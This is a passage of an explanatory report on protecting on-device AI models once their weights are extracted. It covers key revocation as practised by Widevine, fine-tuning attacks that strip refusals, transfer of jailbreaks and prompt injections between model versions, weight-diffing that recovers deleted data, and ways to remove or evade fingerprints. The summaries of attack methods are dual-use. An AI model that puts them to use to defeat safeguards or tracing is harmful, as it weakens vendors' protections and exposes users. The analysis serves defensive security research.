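On 30 March 2023, Google announced that it would revoke individual Widevine devices daily and whole device series on the fourth Tuesday of each month. *DRM Announcements*, published by Axinom, which runs licence servers, still listed this timetable in September 2026 and gave no replacement. The timetable therefore still appears to be in force, but outsiders can't easily check whether Google keeps to it, because it stopped publishing its list of device certificates in 2021.

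Licence servers also have to fetch the list, which Google recommends doing every 24 to 72 hours, according to Axinom's *Device Certificate Status List*. If Google acts at the first opportunity and the service follows this advice, a leaked device can keep getting licences for up to four days. A leaked series can keep getting them for up to 38 days, because the fourth Tuesdays of consecutive months can be 35 days apart.

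The list includes approved certificates as well as revoked ones, and servers refuse unknown devices by default. A service that doesn't update its list will therefore turn away customers with new phones, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the list current. AI vendors could copy this arrangement.

Widevine's software for desktop browsers follows a slower timetable. Google releases a replacement, then revokes all older versions on a date it has announced. The table shows the four rounds of revocation that Axinom lists.

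| Replacement reaches ordinary Chrome users | Google revokes older versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | 6 December 2022 | 42 days |
| 14 August 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 78 days |
| 4 February 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 85 days |
| 28 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 84 days |

Each round was a response to security problems, yet the gap doubled after 2022. Makers of other browsers based on Chrome's code get the replacement two or three weeks after Chrome does, so their users have less time. In 2022 they had only 21 days.

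Some people don't update their browsers in time, even with a 78-day deadline. Jauch reported in *Widevine revoked CDMs* that more licences were refused after the cut-off in October 2024, and advised services to get affected users to update their browsers. Google has also reduced what an attacker can take from a desktop browser. In September 2025, Chrome stopped storing licences for offline viewing, so viewers now need a connection each time they watch.

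### Why companies hesitate to revoke shared keys

Revoking a shared key forces every device that uses it to get a new one. If 10 million devices share a key and 5% of them miss the replacement, revocation cuts off 500,000 customers to stop perhaps a handful of pirates.

On 23 June 2021, Google revoked a certificate that many phones with Android 10 and 11 shared. Licence requests then failed on a wide variety of phones, and Google restored the certificate the same day. Pingoru's *DRMtoday incident* (2021) reproduces the status notice from DRMtoday, a licence service whose staff had to ask Google whether the revocation was intentional.

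The companies that lose customers through revocation often aren't the ones that lose money through piracy. A studio wants an insecure phone cut off, but the streaming service gets the complaint from the subscriber whose phone no longer works. Since version 4.3, Microsoft's PlayReady server software has let services ignore individual entries on the revocation list. Google lets services override some Widevine revocations, but not permanent ones.

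PallyCon, a licence provider, used this freedom until 24 May 2022, overriding Widevine revocations by default to spare its customers sudden outages. The revoked phones had known security flaws and could no longer receive updates. In *WideLeak*, Patat, Sabt and Fouque tested ten streaming apps and found that seven still played films on a phone from 2013 that had long stopped receiving updates, although Amazon's app used its own protection to do so. They describe this as a trade-off between security and availability, since a service that follows every revocation has fewer potential customers.

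Canal+, by contrast, had permanently shut down its film library on some models of set-top box by October 2023, according to media reports that Security Explorations cites. That stops the leak through those boxes but also takes the service away from every honest customer who has one.

AACS was designed to avoid this problem by giving each player its own keys, so that blacklisting one would leave the rest working. Separate keys help most when they are hard to extract. If a design flaw lets an attacker extract the keys from one player in an afternoon, the attacker can buy another of the same model and do it again. The authority must then blacklist players one by one or cut off the whole model line.

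### Where the comparison with models fails

A film service releases new films every week, so revoking a pirate's key keeps the pirate from films they still want. An AI model is a single work, so an attacker who has copied it already has all of it, and revoking the key afterwards doesn't take any of it away.

New versions of a model are a little like new films, but they have far more in common with earlier releases. If an old copy gives its owner a share s of what the new version offers, revocation can deny them only the remaining 1 − s. This share is close to zero for two different films, but it may be close to one for two monthly releases of a small language model such as Phi Silica. Revocation protects more when a new version is much better than the last, or when the model depends on a steady supply of fresh documents.

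Models may also stay valuable for longer. The formula C / (C + L) applies to a single model if C is the average time until somebody extracts it. If C is three weeks and the useful life L is a year, the vendor keeps 3/55, or about 5%, of the value of protection, compared with 20% for the disc that sells for 12 weeks. Three weeks is only an illustration, and a well-protected model could take much longer to extract.

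Revenue is also the wrong measure for a model withdrawn because it is dangerous. Studios can tolerate a leak after a film has made most of its money, but a model that helps people do serious harm may be just as harmful a year after its release.

AI vendors have one advantage over film studios. An attacker can copy a whole film by recording the screen, but recording a model's answers provides only material for training a surrogate.

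### What AI vendors can still learn

Separate keys for each device are worth having for models too. A vendor can encrypt the weights once, then encrypt the short key to that file separately for each device. The vendor has to set this up before release, because it can't turn a shared key into separate ones after shipping it.

The vendor should also find out how a key leaked before relying on its replacement. SlySoft and Security Explorations both had a spare key when the first was revoked, so a vendor should assume a capable attacker has one too. Fixing the vulnerability that leaked the key matters more than getting through the list quickly, although a 90-day delay gives the attacker time to find another.

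Google releases the replacement, announces a date, and then revokes the old key, which is a sensible sequence for an ordinary key change. A vendor withdrawing a dangerous model can't wait 12 weeks, but it can first test the revocation on a few thousand devices for an hour. A test like that would probably have caught the Android mistake of 2021.

If resellers or employers run the servers that enforce revocation, some of them will override it to keep their customers happy. The vendor should decide before release which revocations they may override, and allow no exceptions for the most serious. Widevine already allows no exceptions for permanent revocations, and Axinom's *Widevine API* added separate error codes for temporary and permanent revocation in February 2026.

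Felten and Halderman's dilemma about blacklisting is more serious for AI models than for films. Suppose a vendor learns that a customer has extracted a model's weights but is using them only in private. Revoking the customer's key denies them the next version, but it also removes one of their reasons to keep the current weights secret. If publication would be much worse than private use, the vendor may do better to sue before revoking the key.

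## What an extracted copy can still do

A customer who has already extracted the weights still has a working model after the vendor revokes the key. Revocation lists, leases and updates all act through the official runtime, so they don't affect a copy running in other software.

A new official version can still make the old copy less useful. How much less depends on what the copy's owner wants to do with it.

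### Running the old model

An extracted copy keeps working as well as it did on the day it was extracted, and it keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose a vendor withdraws a medical advice model because it gets doses wrong. Users of the official app will get the corrected version, but the copy will keep giving wrong doses. Some people may use the copy without knowing it, because another company could build it into its own app.

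An extracted copy also keeps any private data in the old weights. Under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to delete their data, and the most thorough way to remove it from a model is to retrain without it. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested what this achieves when someone has kept the old version. They trained two small open models on collections of text, then retrained them from the same starting point without a tenth of the passages. They gave each version the first half of a deleted passage and counted how often it completed the rest word for word.

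On one collection, the retrained Llama 2 model completed 1.3% of the deleted passages, while the old one completed 38.4%. For the smaller Phi-1.5, the figures were 0.4% and 10.1%. Retraining therefore removed nearly all of the private text from the official version but left the copy unchanged. These rates are probably higher than an attacker would usually achieve, because the researchers trained the models directly on the passages and supplied half of each one.

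### Removing the safeguards

Vendors train language models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with special defences, against nine ways of removing safeguards.

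The researchers made 40 attempts to find the best settings for each attack on each model, and counted only altered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, some altered models stopped refusing but also lost most of their ability. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means specific and convincing help. Under the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74.

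The defences made little difference. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights reached 0.88, and the same model with a defence called CRL reached 0.87. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but also cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were as easy to alter as the small ones.

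Some defences work against a weaker attacker. Booster, a defence the researchers had tuned, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when they limited the amount of retraining and the share of harmful examples. Against the full attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82. A review that Hossain and colleagues cite found that developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of training steps, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers test them.

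A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with biological knowledge that people could misuse, and its filtered models appeared to resist more retraining than any earlier study had tried. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which is harder than getting it to talk about something it already knows. But filtering doesn't stop people from supplying the missing material in a prompt. It also has to happen before release, so filtering the data for version 8 doesn't change a copy of version 7.

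Attackers don't always need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could do so about half the time when given ten attempts. With an extracted copy, they can make as many attempts as they like, and the vendor can't stop them by suspending an account.

### Fooling the new version

An old copy can also help an attacker find inputs that fool its replacement. Suppose an old image filter gives each picture a score of 2a + b, where a and b measure two features, and blocks anything above 10. A picture with a = 4 and b = 4 scores 12. Lowering a to 2.5 reduces the score to 9, which gets the picture past the old filter. The same change can get it past the new filter when the two models rely on the same features.

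If the new filter uses 1.9a + 1.2b, the altered picture scores 9.55 and still gets through. If it uses 0.5a + 2.5b, the altered picture scores 11.25 and the filter blocks it. Both new filters would have blocked the original picture, so the vendor couldn't tell them apart by testing ordinary pictures.

Real models have far more features, but similarity matters in much the same way. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open language models from three families with 10,329 prompts designed to get past safeguards. They measured how similar two models were by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often the same prompts were close neighbours in both models' representations. When two models were very similar, the prompts that worked best on one reliably worked on the other. Attacks also transferred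 between some less similar models, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee safety.

The researchers then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. This made the two more similar, and attacks designed on the first worked better on the second. Someone with an old copy could likewise train it on the new version's answers.

Fine-tuning a model doesn't remove the weaknesses it started with. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that attacks designed on a public model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than attacks designed on unrelated models did.

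#### Measured transfer rates

Three studies measured how often attacks carry over between related models.

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) simulated the leak of an image classifier whose owner then trains a replacement, for four tasks including recognising faces and skin cancers. Each replacement had the same architecture and main training data as the leaked version, plus some unrelated images to make it different. The researchers altered pictures so that the leaked version would give a particular wrong answer, then tested them on the replacement.

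Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied instructions hidden in emails and other content to hijack an AI agent that reads them. They designed the attacks using the 4 billion weights of Qwen3-4B, then tried them unchanged on versions with 32 billion and 235 billion weights. The test used 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and included only attacks that had worked at least once on the small model.

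*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four generations of Google's open Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. Mitra ran an automated search three times against each generation, producing a set of attacks each time, and replayed every set on the other three generations. An attack counted as successful only if another AI model classified the answer as harmful.

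| Models | Success on the model used to design the attacks | Success on related models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers retrained for the same task | 97.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3, from 4 billion weights to 32 or 235 billion | 47.5% to 61.3% | 21.7% to 36.0% |
| Gemma, across four generations | 12.3% to 33.7% | 1.4% to 7.9% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different attacks and definitions of success. Mitra's percentages also include attacks that had failed on the original model, but the Gemma result is still low when those are excluded. About 33.7% of the attacks developed on Gemma 3 worked on that model, and 2.4% of the same set worked on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the successful attacks also worked on Gemma 4.

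The differences between the rows fit the finding about similarity. The image classifiers shared their architecture and most of their data, while the Gemma generations differed in size and design. Hofer and colleagues also tried their Qwen attacks on models from other companies. Fewer than 2% succeeded on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

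A monthly update of a model such as Phi Silica is probably more like retraining a classifier than releasing a new generation of Gemma, so vendors shouldn't assume that a routine update will stop attacks designed on the old version.

A persistent attacker may also succeed more often than the low Gemma rates suggest, because Mitra replayed the attacks without changing them. *REPRO* (2026), which describes an automated tool for finding such attacks, reports that prompts designed for Grok-2 often worked on later Grok models after small changes, but gives no rate.

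A newer model is not always harder to attack. In each of Mitra's three runs, attacks developed on Gemma 3 succeeded more often than those developed on Gemma 2, averaging 33.7% and 19.0% respectively. Three runs are too few to rule out chance, and a larger judge model confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. But a vendor replacing a model for safety reasons should test the new one as thoroughly as the old.

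#### What the successor has to change

A new version has to rely on different features to resist attacks built using a leaked one, which is difficult when both versions learn the same task from the same data. Shan and colleagues tested several training methods meant to give models different weaknesses. They counted a replacement as safe if attacks built using the leaked versions succeeded no more than 20% of the time. By that standard, these methods kept replacements safe through about one leak on average. Also varying the architecture and the training algorithm hardly helped.

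Their own system, Neo, accepts that many attacks will transfer and tries to detect them. An input designed on the old model usually fits that model suspiciously well. Neo therefore flags an input x with predicted label y if

loss(new model, x, y) − loss(old model, x, y) ≥ T

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to y, and T is a threshold set using harmless inputs. If the old model gives an altered picture's label a probability of 99% and the new one gives it 40%, the difference is 0.91. For an ordinary picture with probabilities of 95% and 93%, it is only 0.02.

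After one leak, this filter caught at least 99.3% of the attacks it was meant to stop, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless pictures. Neo could recover from roughly seven to ten leaks before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time.

This defense would be much less useful on a phone. The filter has to run the old model on every input, so the phone would need to keep the model the vendor had withdrawn. More seriously, Shan and colleagues assume that the new model and its filter stay on a server where the attacker can't read them. A phone's owner may be able to extract both and design new attacks against them directly.

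The vendor of an on-device model can collect new training data and make larger changes when updating it. Before releasing the new version, the vendor can design attacks on the old one and count how many still work on the new one. This test measures only whether old attacks transfer, so a good result is no longer reassuring once someone extracts the new version too.

### What updates give away

Each update also lets the attacker compare the new weights with the old copy. Attackers have long compared patched programs with earlier versions to find the flaw the patch fixed, and researchers can now do something similar with weights.

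Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and look for the largest patterns in the difference. These patterns often correspond to what the fine-tuning added or removed. In three models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, the method detected 36% to 95% of the prompts about those topics. It sometimes restored part of the forgotten knowledge. Defenders can also use it to find hidden behaviour planted in a public model.

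Another method compares the two models' internal activations on the first few words of unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that even these differences can show what the fine-tuning was for. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), nobody had previously compared the two approaches, so the published results for each don't show which reveals more. Both should work best when an update has one narrow purpose. A vendor could probably make a fix harder to identify by bundling it with many unrelated changes, but it shouldn't delay an urgent fix to do so.

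Devices that haven't updated yet are most at risk from these comparisons. An attacker who works out which phishing messages the new filter has learned to catch can send those messages to everyone who still has the old filter.

#### Recovering deleted data

Comparing versions can also expose the data that a vendor was trying to delete. If the old model gives a surname a 40% chance of being the next word and the retrained model gives it 10%, the drop suggests that the name came from a deleted passage. Wu and colleagues used such differences to guide text generation. With both versions of Llama 2, they recovered 43.8% of the deleted passages exactly, compared with 38.4% from the old version alone. With Phi-1.5, the rate more than doubled, from 10.1% to 22.4%.

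Retraining can make deleted data easier to extract for someone who kept the old version. Retraining is still worth doing, because people who have only the new version can recover almost none of the deleted data. But the vendor shouldn't tell the person who asked for deletion that their data is gone from every copy.

#### Recovering a base model

Several adapted versions can together reveal a base model that the vendor never released. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, demonstrated this with a method called Spectral DeTuning. It applies when a vendor merges a different low-rank adapter into the same base for each version. Each published weight matrix then has the form

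Wᵢ = W + BᵢAᵢ

where W is the same in every version and BᵢAᵢ is the adapter's change. The method starts with the average of the published matrices as a rough guess at W. It uses that guess to estimate each adapter's change, subtracts the changes to get a better guess, and repeats the process.

Five versions were enough to recover an image classifier almost perfectly. For Mistral 7B, an open language model, the calculation took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and restored the model to its state before its developers trained it to follow human preferences. If a vendor had relied on that training to make the model safe, the attacker would have undone it without any retraining.

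At the time, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family that had been released in this form by its developer. The method also requires low-rank changes, so it doesn't directly apply to updates that retrain all the weights. Ahn and colleagues later tested their LoREnc design against it. LoREnc removes the largest patterns from the base model, so the recovered weights stayed far from the originals even when the attacker had many adapters. Without such protection, each merged version a vendor ships gives an attacker more evidence about the base, as does each new disguise on the same weights.

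### When an old copy stops mattering

Many extracted copies lose their value because a better model becomes available for free. In July 2026, PrismML released Bonsai 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights that runs on an iPhone. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* lists the smaller version at about 3.9 gigabytes, roughly the size of the Gemini Nano file in Chrome. PrismML made it that small by storing each weight in about one bit.

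In PrismML's tests on 15 benchmarks, the smaller version kept 90% of the full-size model's performance, with larger losses in image understanding and following instructions. It generates about 11 tokens a second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, and anyone can use it under its licence. Few people with such a phone would have reason to seek out the public 2024 copy of Gemini Nano as a general assistant.

The same reasoning applies to removing safeguards. The TamperBench results show that someone who wants a model that never refuses can start with an open one, so an extracted copy adds little danger if it is no more capable than open models. A copy of a leading model would be more dangerous, but perhaps only until open models catch up. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

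An extracted detector can remain useful to an attacker even when an open model is better at recognising explicit pictures, because the open model doesn't show which pictures the filter on other people's phones will miss. The extracted SafetyCore detector can help an attacker find those pictures for as long as the phones run the same model or a close relative.

Better open models don't make private data less sensitive. Exposing a patient's diagnosis may do as much harm in ten years as it would now, and no public model gives an attacker a substitute for it.

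Specialised models can also keep their value for years, because the data behind them is so hard to collect. Shan and colleagues cite a set of 10,015 skin images that took 20 years to assemble. A competitor can't download an equally good model if nobody else has comparable data. The vendor can't easily collect new data either, so it will probably have to train a replacement on the same images. That makes attacks designed on the old copy more likely to work on the new model.

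## Tracing leaked copies and limiting what is shipped

A vendor can't switch off a leaked copy of a model, but it may be able to prove where the copy came from. To do so, it hides a mark in the weights before release and looks for the mark later. A watermark is the same in every copy and shows whose model it is. A per-device fingerprint differs from copy to copy and shows whose copy leaked. (Researchers often use "fingerprint" for both.)

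A vendor can test a copy for marks only after finding it. If someone runs an extracted model privately, the vendor has nothing to test. Marks therefore mainly help against people who publish the weights or build a product on them.

### Embedding and reading a mark

One method teaches the model secret answers to secret questions. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) have the model rank the possible next words after a question. They skip the most likely words, which together have about an 80% chance, and pick at random from the next three, so the answer makes sense but is unusual. They then fine-tune the model to give that answer. They added 24,576 of these question-answer pairs to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and its benchmark scores hardly fell.

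To test a suspicious chatbot, the vendor asks the secret questions and counts the matches, without needing to see the weights. An unmarked model will sometimes give a chosen answer by luck. If the vendor picked each answer from k candidates, asks M questions and claims the model when more than m answers match, the chance of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With three candidates and 100 questions, a threshold of 60 matches keeps this chance below one in a million. A threshold of 40 only keeps it below 41%, which is too weak a limit to be useful as evidence. With 1,000 questions, a threshold of 400 lowers the limit to about one in 7,000, so having many pairs helps. The vendor also needs spare pairs because other copiers can filter out any question it reveals as evidence.

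A false match could lead the vendor to accuse an honest company of theft. Even a true match shows only that the suspect model descends from the vendor's, and its operator may have a licence. If a per-device fingerprint matches, the device's owner may also be a victim, since malware could have copied the file.

Another method marks the wording of the model's answers. At each step, a secret key divides the possible tokens into green and red ones, and the vendor trains the model to favour green, perhaps only when it writes French. If a quarter of tokens are green, 1,000 tokens from an unmarked model should include about 250 green ones. Chance would produce 300 or more only about once in 7,600 samples of that length, but 30 green tokens in a sample of 100 would prove nothing.

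This kind of mark can badly damage the text. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published version and gave it 500 story prompts in French. An AI judge's average score for the stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73, although accuracy on a French benchmark dropped only from 64% to 61%. To reduce the damage, they favour a green token only when it is nearly as likely as the model's first choice. This makes the mark fainter in each answer, but the vendor can combine the evidence from many answers.

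### Marking models in finished apps

Many app developers don't know how to mark their models. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents a tool that would let an app store add the marks after the developer submits the finished app.

THEMIS takes the model out of the app, rebuilds it in an editable form, changes some of its weights and puts it back. The marked model then gives a chosen wrong label to pictures containing a small secret pattern. Models in apps usually can't be trained further as they stand, so THEMIS calculates the new weights directly. The last layer multiplies a list of features by a weight matrix to get a score for each label. THEMIS feeds in pictures with the pattern, swaps the scores of the right label and the chosen wrong one, and solves for the weights that produce the swapped scores.

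The researchers tried THEMIS on 403 Android apps from Google Play. It succeeded on 327 (81.14%), meaning that the app still ran and responded to the pattern as planned. THEMIS failed when it couldn't repackage an app or extract an encrypted model. To claim a suspicious model, the store would require it to give the wrong label to at least 40% of the test pictures. The researchers set this threshold by comparing 100 marked models with 100 unmarked ones.

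In laboratory tests with plenty of suitable pictures, marking a model lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers had to synthesise the pictures, one model lost 12.8 points. That loss would be far too large for one of the real apps, which looks for skin cancer. In that app, the secret pattern makes the model mistake a melanoma for another kind of lesion, so a store that used THEMIS would add a hidden fault to a medical product.

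The evidence that these marks are hard to remove is weak. THEMIS tested only attackers who train a surrogate on the marked model's answers, reasoning that attackers can't retrain models in apps because those models are read-only. But THEMIS itself makes such models editable, and REOM did much the same for SafetyCore's detector. THEMIS also extracted 19 of 21 encrypted models, compared with seven for the tool Sun and colleagues used in 2020.

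### Removing marks

The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual ways to alter a copied model, including retraining it, compressing it and merging its weights with another model's. Any of these may remove a mark, even if the person doing it doesn't know the mark is there.

The share of marks that survive ordinary retraining varies widely. In *DNF* (2026), one scheme's marks fell to 0% and another's stayed at 100%. The surviving marks used rare tokens as triggers, which are easier for a copier to spot and block. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues added 1,024 marks, of which 77% survived. The marks in *ForgetMark* (2026) faded as retraining continued. Retraining aimed at the marks is better at removing them, and *MEraser* (2025) reports that it removed all of them while the model still performed well.

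Compression is less of a threat to the marks. Marks still worked after quantisation in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026). Pruning, which deletes the less important weights, only weakened the marks in *MEraser*, even when the researchers removed 20% of the weights.

In *MEraser*, merging completely removed a well-known kind of rare-token mark, but in *ForgetMark* the same kind partly survived. The result probably depends on which model the copier mixes in and in what proportion.

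A company that runs a copied model can also leave the marks in the weights but keep them from showing in the answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works because a marked model gives its secret answers unusually high probability. If the company blocks the most likely words whenever their probability is that high, the secret answers disappear and most ordinary answers stay good. With this and similar attacks, the researchers defeated every check for eight of ten schemes and 94% of checks for a ninth. They defeated 65% of checks for the tenth, which marks the wording of answers, so a vendor that asked enough questions might still detect the copy.

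A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a model is not a copy, and marks work best against careless copiers, such as the makers of Llama3-V. In 2024, according to Nasery, Contente and colleagues, public scrutiny showed that this model derived from another group's model without credit, and its makers withdrew it.

### How two owners can defeat a fingerprint

Per-device fingerprints have an extra weakness because owners can compare their copies. Suppose a vendor marks a copy by raising certain weights by 0.02. Two such weights can label four devices: A has neither mark, B has only the second, C has only the first, and D has both.

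If the owners of B and C subtract one file from the other, the result is zero for every weight except the two marked ones. They can then average the copies. A weight that was 0.50 in one file and 0.52 in the other becomes 0.51, and the vendor can't tell whether the mark is there. Or they can raise both weights so that their copy matches D, whose owner wasn't involved.

Averaging also works on real models. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that several users can easily combine their copies of an image generator into one whose mark doesn't reliably match any of theirs. The paper's defence is designed to make the combined model work badly.

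A vendor can also give each mark to more than one device. With six marks, it can use one for every pair of devices:

| Device | Mark 1 | Mark 2 | Mark 3 | Mark 4 | Mark 5 | Mark 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

When the owners of A and B compare these copies, they find marks 2 to 5. They can't find mark 1, because it is the same in both files. If they erase the marks they found, mark 1 remains, and only A and B had it.

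Six marks still aren't enough against cleverer owners. A and B could erase marks 3 and 5 but keep 2 and 4, leaving a copy with marks 1, 2 and 4. The original copies of A, B and C each had two of those marks, so the vendor would suspect all three owners, even though C is innocent. If A, B and C worked together, they could erase every mark, because no mark is in all three copies.

Practical codes assign many more marks at random. To label 2,048 copies, a vendor that ignored collusion would need only 11 marks, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues simulated groups of three colluders and needed about 2,048 marks, with some 500 in each copy, to identify at least one colluder almost every time. They prove that a sufficient number of marks grows in proportion to

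2ᴷ Kᴷ⁺¹ ln(N/δ)

where K is the largest group of colluders, N is the number of copies and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Going from two colluders to three multiplies this by about 20, and going from three to four multiplies it by another 25. Extra customers cost much less. If δ is 1%, marking 10 million copies instead of 2,048 takes only about 70% more.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues don't expect large groups of owners to collude, because a group that runs K models for every question needs K times the compute. But owners can instead average their copies once and then run only the resulting model. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that plain marks are not enough against averaging, and that training them to withstand it helps.

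A mistake is also worse than with a watermark, because the vendor would be accusing one of its own customers. *ZK-Trace* (2026) notes that DeepMarks, an earlier system with anti-collusion codes, assumes that the vendor can read the marks exactly. DeepMarks also sets no limit on false accusations that holds for colluding groups of every size. Tracing also requires giving each device its own version of at least part of the model, so the vendor can no longer send everyone the same 4-gigabyte file and signed hash.

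### Takedown requests

When weights appear in public, the vendor can ask websites to remove them, usually under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the United States. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA language model, which it had released in February 2023 only to researchers it approved.

The following month, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to download through several torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice about a repository called llama-dl, and GitHub applied it to all 403 linked repositories.

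The leaker had apparently left in the files a personal identifier meant for tracing leaks. Identifying the source of a leak doesn't recover the weights, though, and Analytics India Magazine reported that the torrent was still available days later and that Meta did not seem to have acted.

Vice reported that the head of Hugging Face warned users against uploading the LLaMA weights. Copies still ended up on his site. In February 2025, Hugging Face's *llama-7b* page showed 193,615 downloads in a month for the version with 7 billion weights. In September 2026, three and a half years after the leak, Hugging Face's *LLaMA-1-65B-GGUF* page still offered the largest version. Both pages limit use to people with Meta's permission, and neither shows that its files came from the leak. Meta may also have lost interest in removing copies, since it released later Llama models much more openly. The case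 shows how long copies can last, but not how many would have survived a determined effort to remove them.

A takedown request can also fail on legal grounds. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* lets the user send a counter-notice, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. Freire (2026) explains in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* that US law protects only works by human authors. A draft counter-notice on GitHub Gist argued that LLaMA's weights were the product of mathematics, not creative expression. A vendor that supplies weights under a contract has a firmer claim against a customer who leaks them, but the contract doesn't bind strangers who download them.

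Freire's article describes a code leak that shows another limit of takedowns. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. According to *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026), no weights leaked. Takedown requests removed more than 8,000 copies from GitHub. But within hours of the leak, a developer had used AI to translate the code into another programming language, and that version stayed up. Someone with leaked weights could do something similar by training a surrogate.

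Torrents are harder still to remove, because there is no central copy. In *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, Pirate Face offers open models through links that it says "can never be taken down". Takedown requests are still worth sending, since they take little effort and stop people who wouldn't search for long from finding a copy.

### Deciding what to put on the device

A vendor has far more control before release, when it can decide which abilities to ship and which to keep on its own server. For example, a phone assistant could summarise messages locally but send detailed chemistry questions to a larger model on the server. Someone who extracted the phone's model would get a summariser, and the vendor could still withdraw the larger model quickly. This works only if the small model lacks the dangerous ability. Leaving the feature out of the app's menus would not stop someone with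 a copy of the model from asking it those questions directly.

A narrower model is safer for the same reason. A classifier that can only choose among four labels can't be made to write a phishing message, whereas a general language model can, even if its vendor has instructed it to write only summaries. The vendor could instead withhold a few essential weights from the device, as SLIP does, but then the model needs a connection to run.

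The final decision can also stay on the server. Some loan apps use an on-device model to check that the camera is seeing a live person. Someone who controls the phone can alter the app to report that the check passed, without having to fool the model. The lender should therefore treat the phone's result as one piece of evidence and make its own checks before paying out. A server can also limit the number of attempts per account and detect repeated attempts with slightly different pictures.

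A vendor shouldn't rely on a local detector alone to prevent serious harm, because an attacker can study it. A second check on the server helps most when it uses information that isn't on the phone. For example, a phishing filter on the server could count how many people had received the same message that hour, and an attacker couldn't learn how to change that count by studying the filter extracted from the phone.

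These precautions also affect honest users, who lose some or all of the privacy, speed and offline use of an on-device model when a function moves to a server. THEMIS notes that using a server also takes more bandwidth. A 4-megabyte photo takes 3.2 seconds just to upload at 10 megabits per second. A camera that records 30 frames a second has only 33 milliseconds for each frame, so a server on a slow connection could not check them all in time.

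Privacy is sometimes reason enough to accept a weaker filter. If Google moved SafetyCore's detector to a server, attackers could no longer study its weights, but people's most private pictures would have to leave their phones for checking. That loss of privacy would outweigh the benefit, because the feature blurs unwelcome images, and a recipient who sees one can still block the sender. A lender already needs a connection to pay out a loan, so a check on its server is much less of a burden on the customer.

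A ship at sea may be unable to reach a server, so the vendor of its maintenance assistant has to put everything the crew needs on board. The vendor should leave out any ability that it couldn't accept a stranger having.
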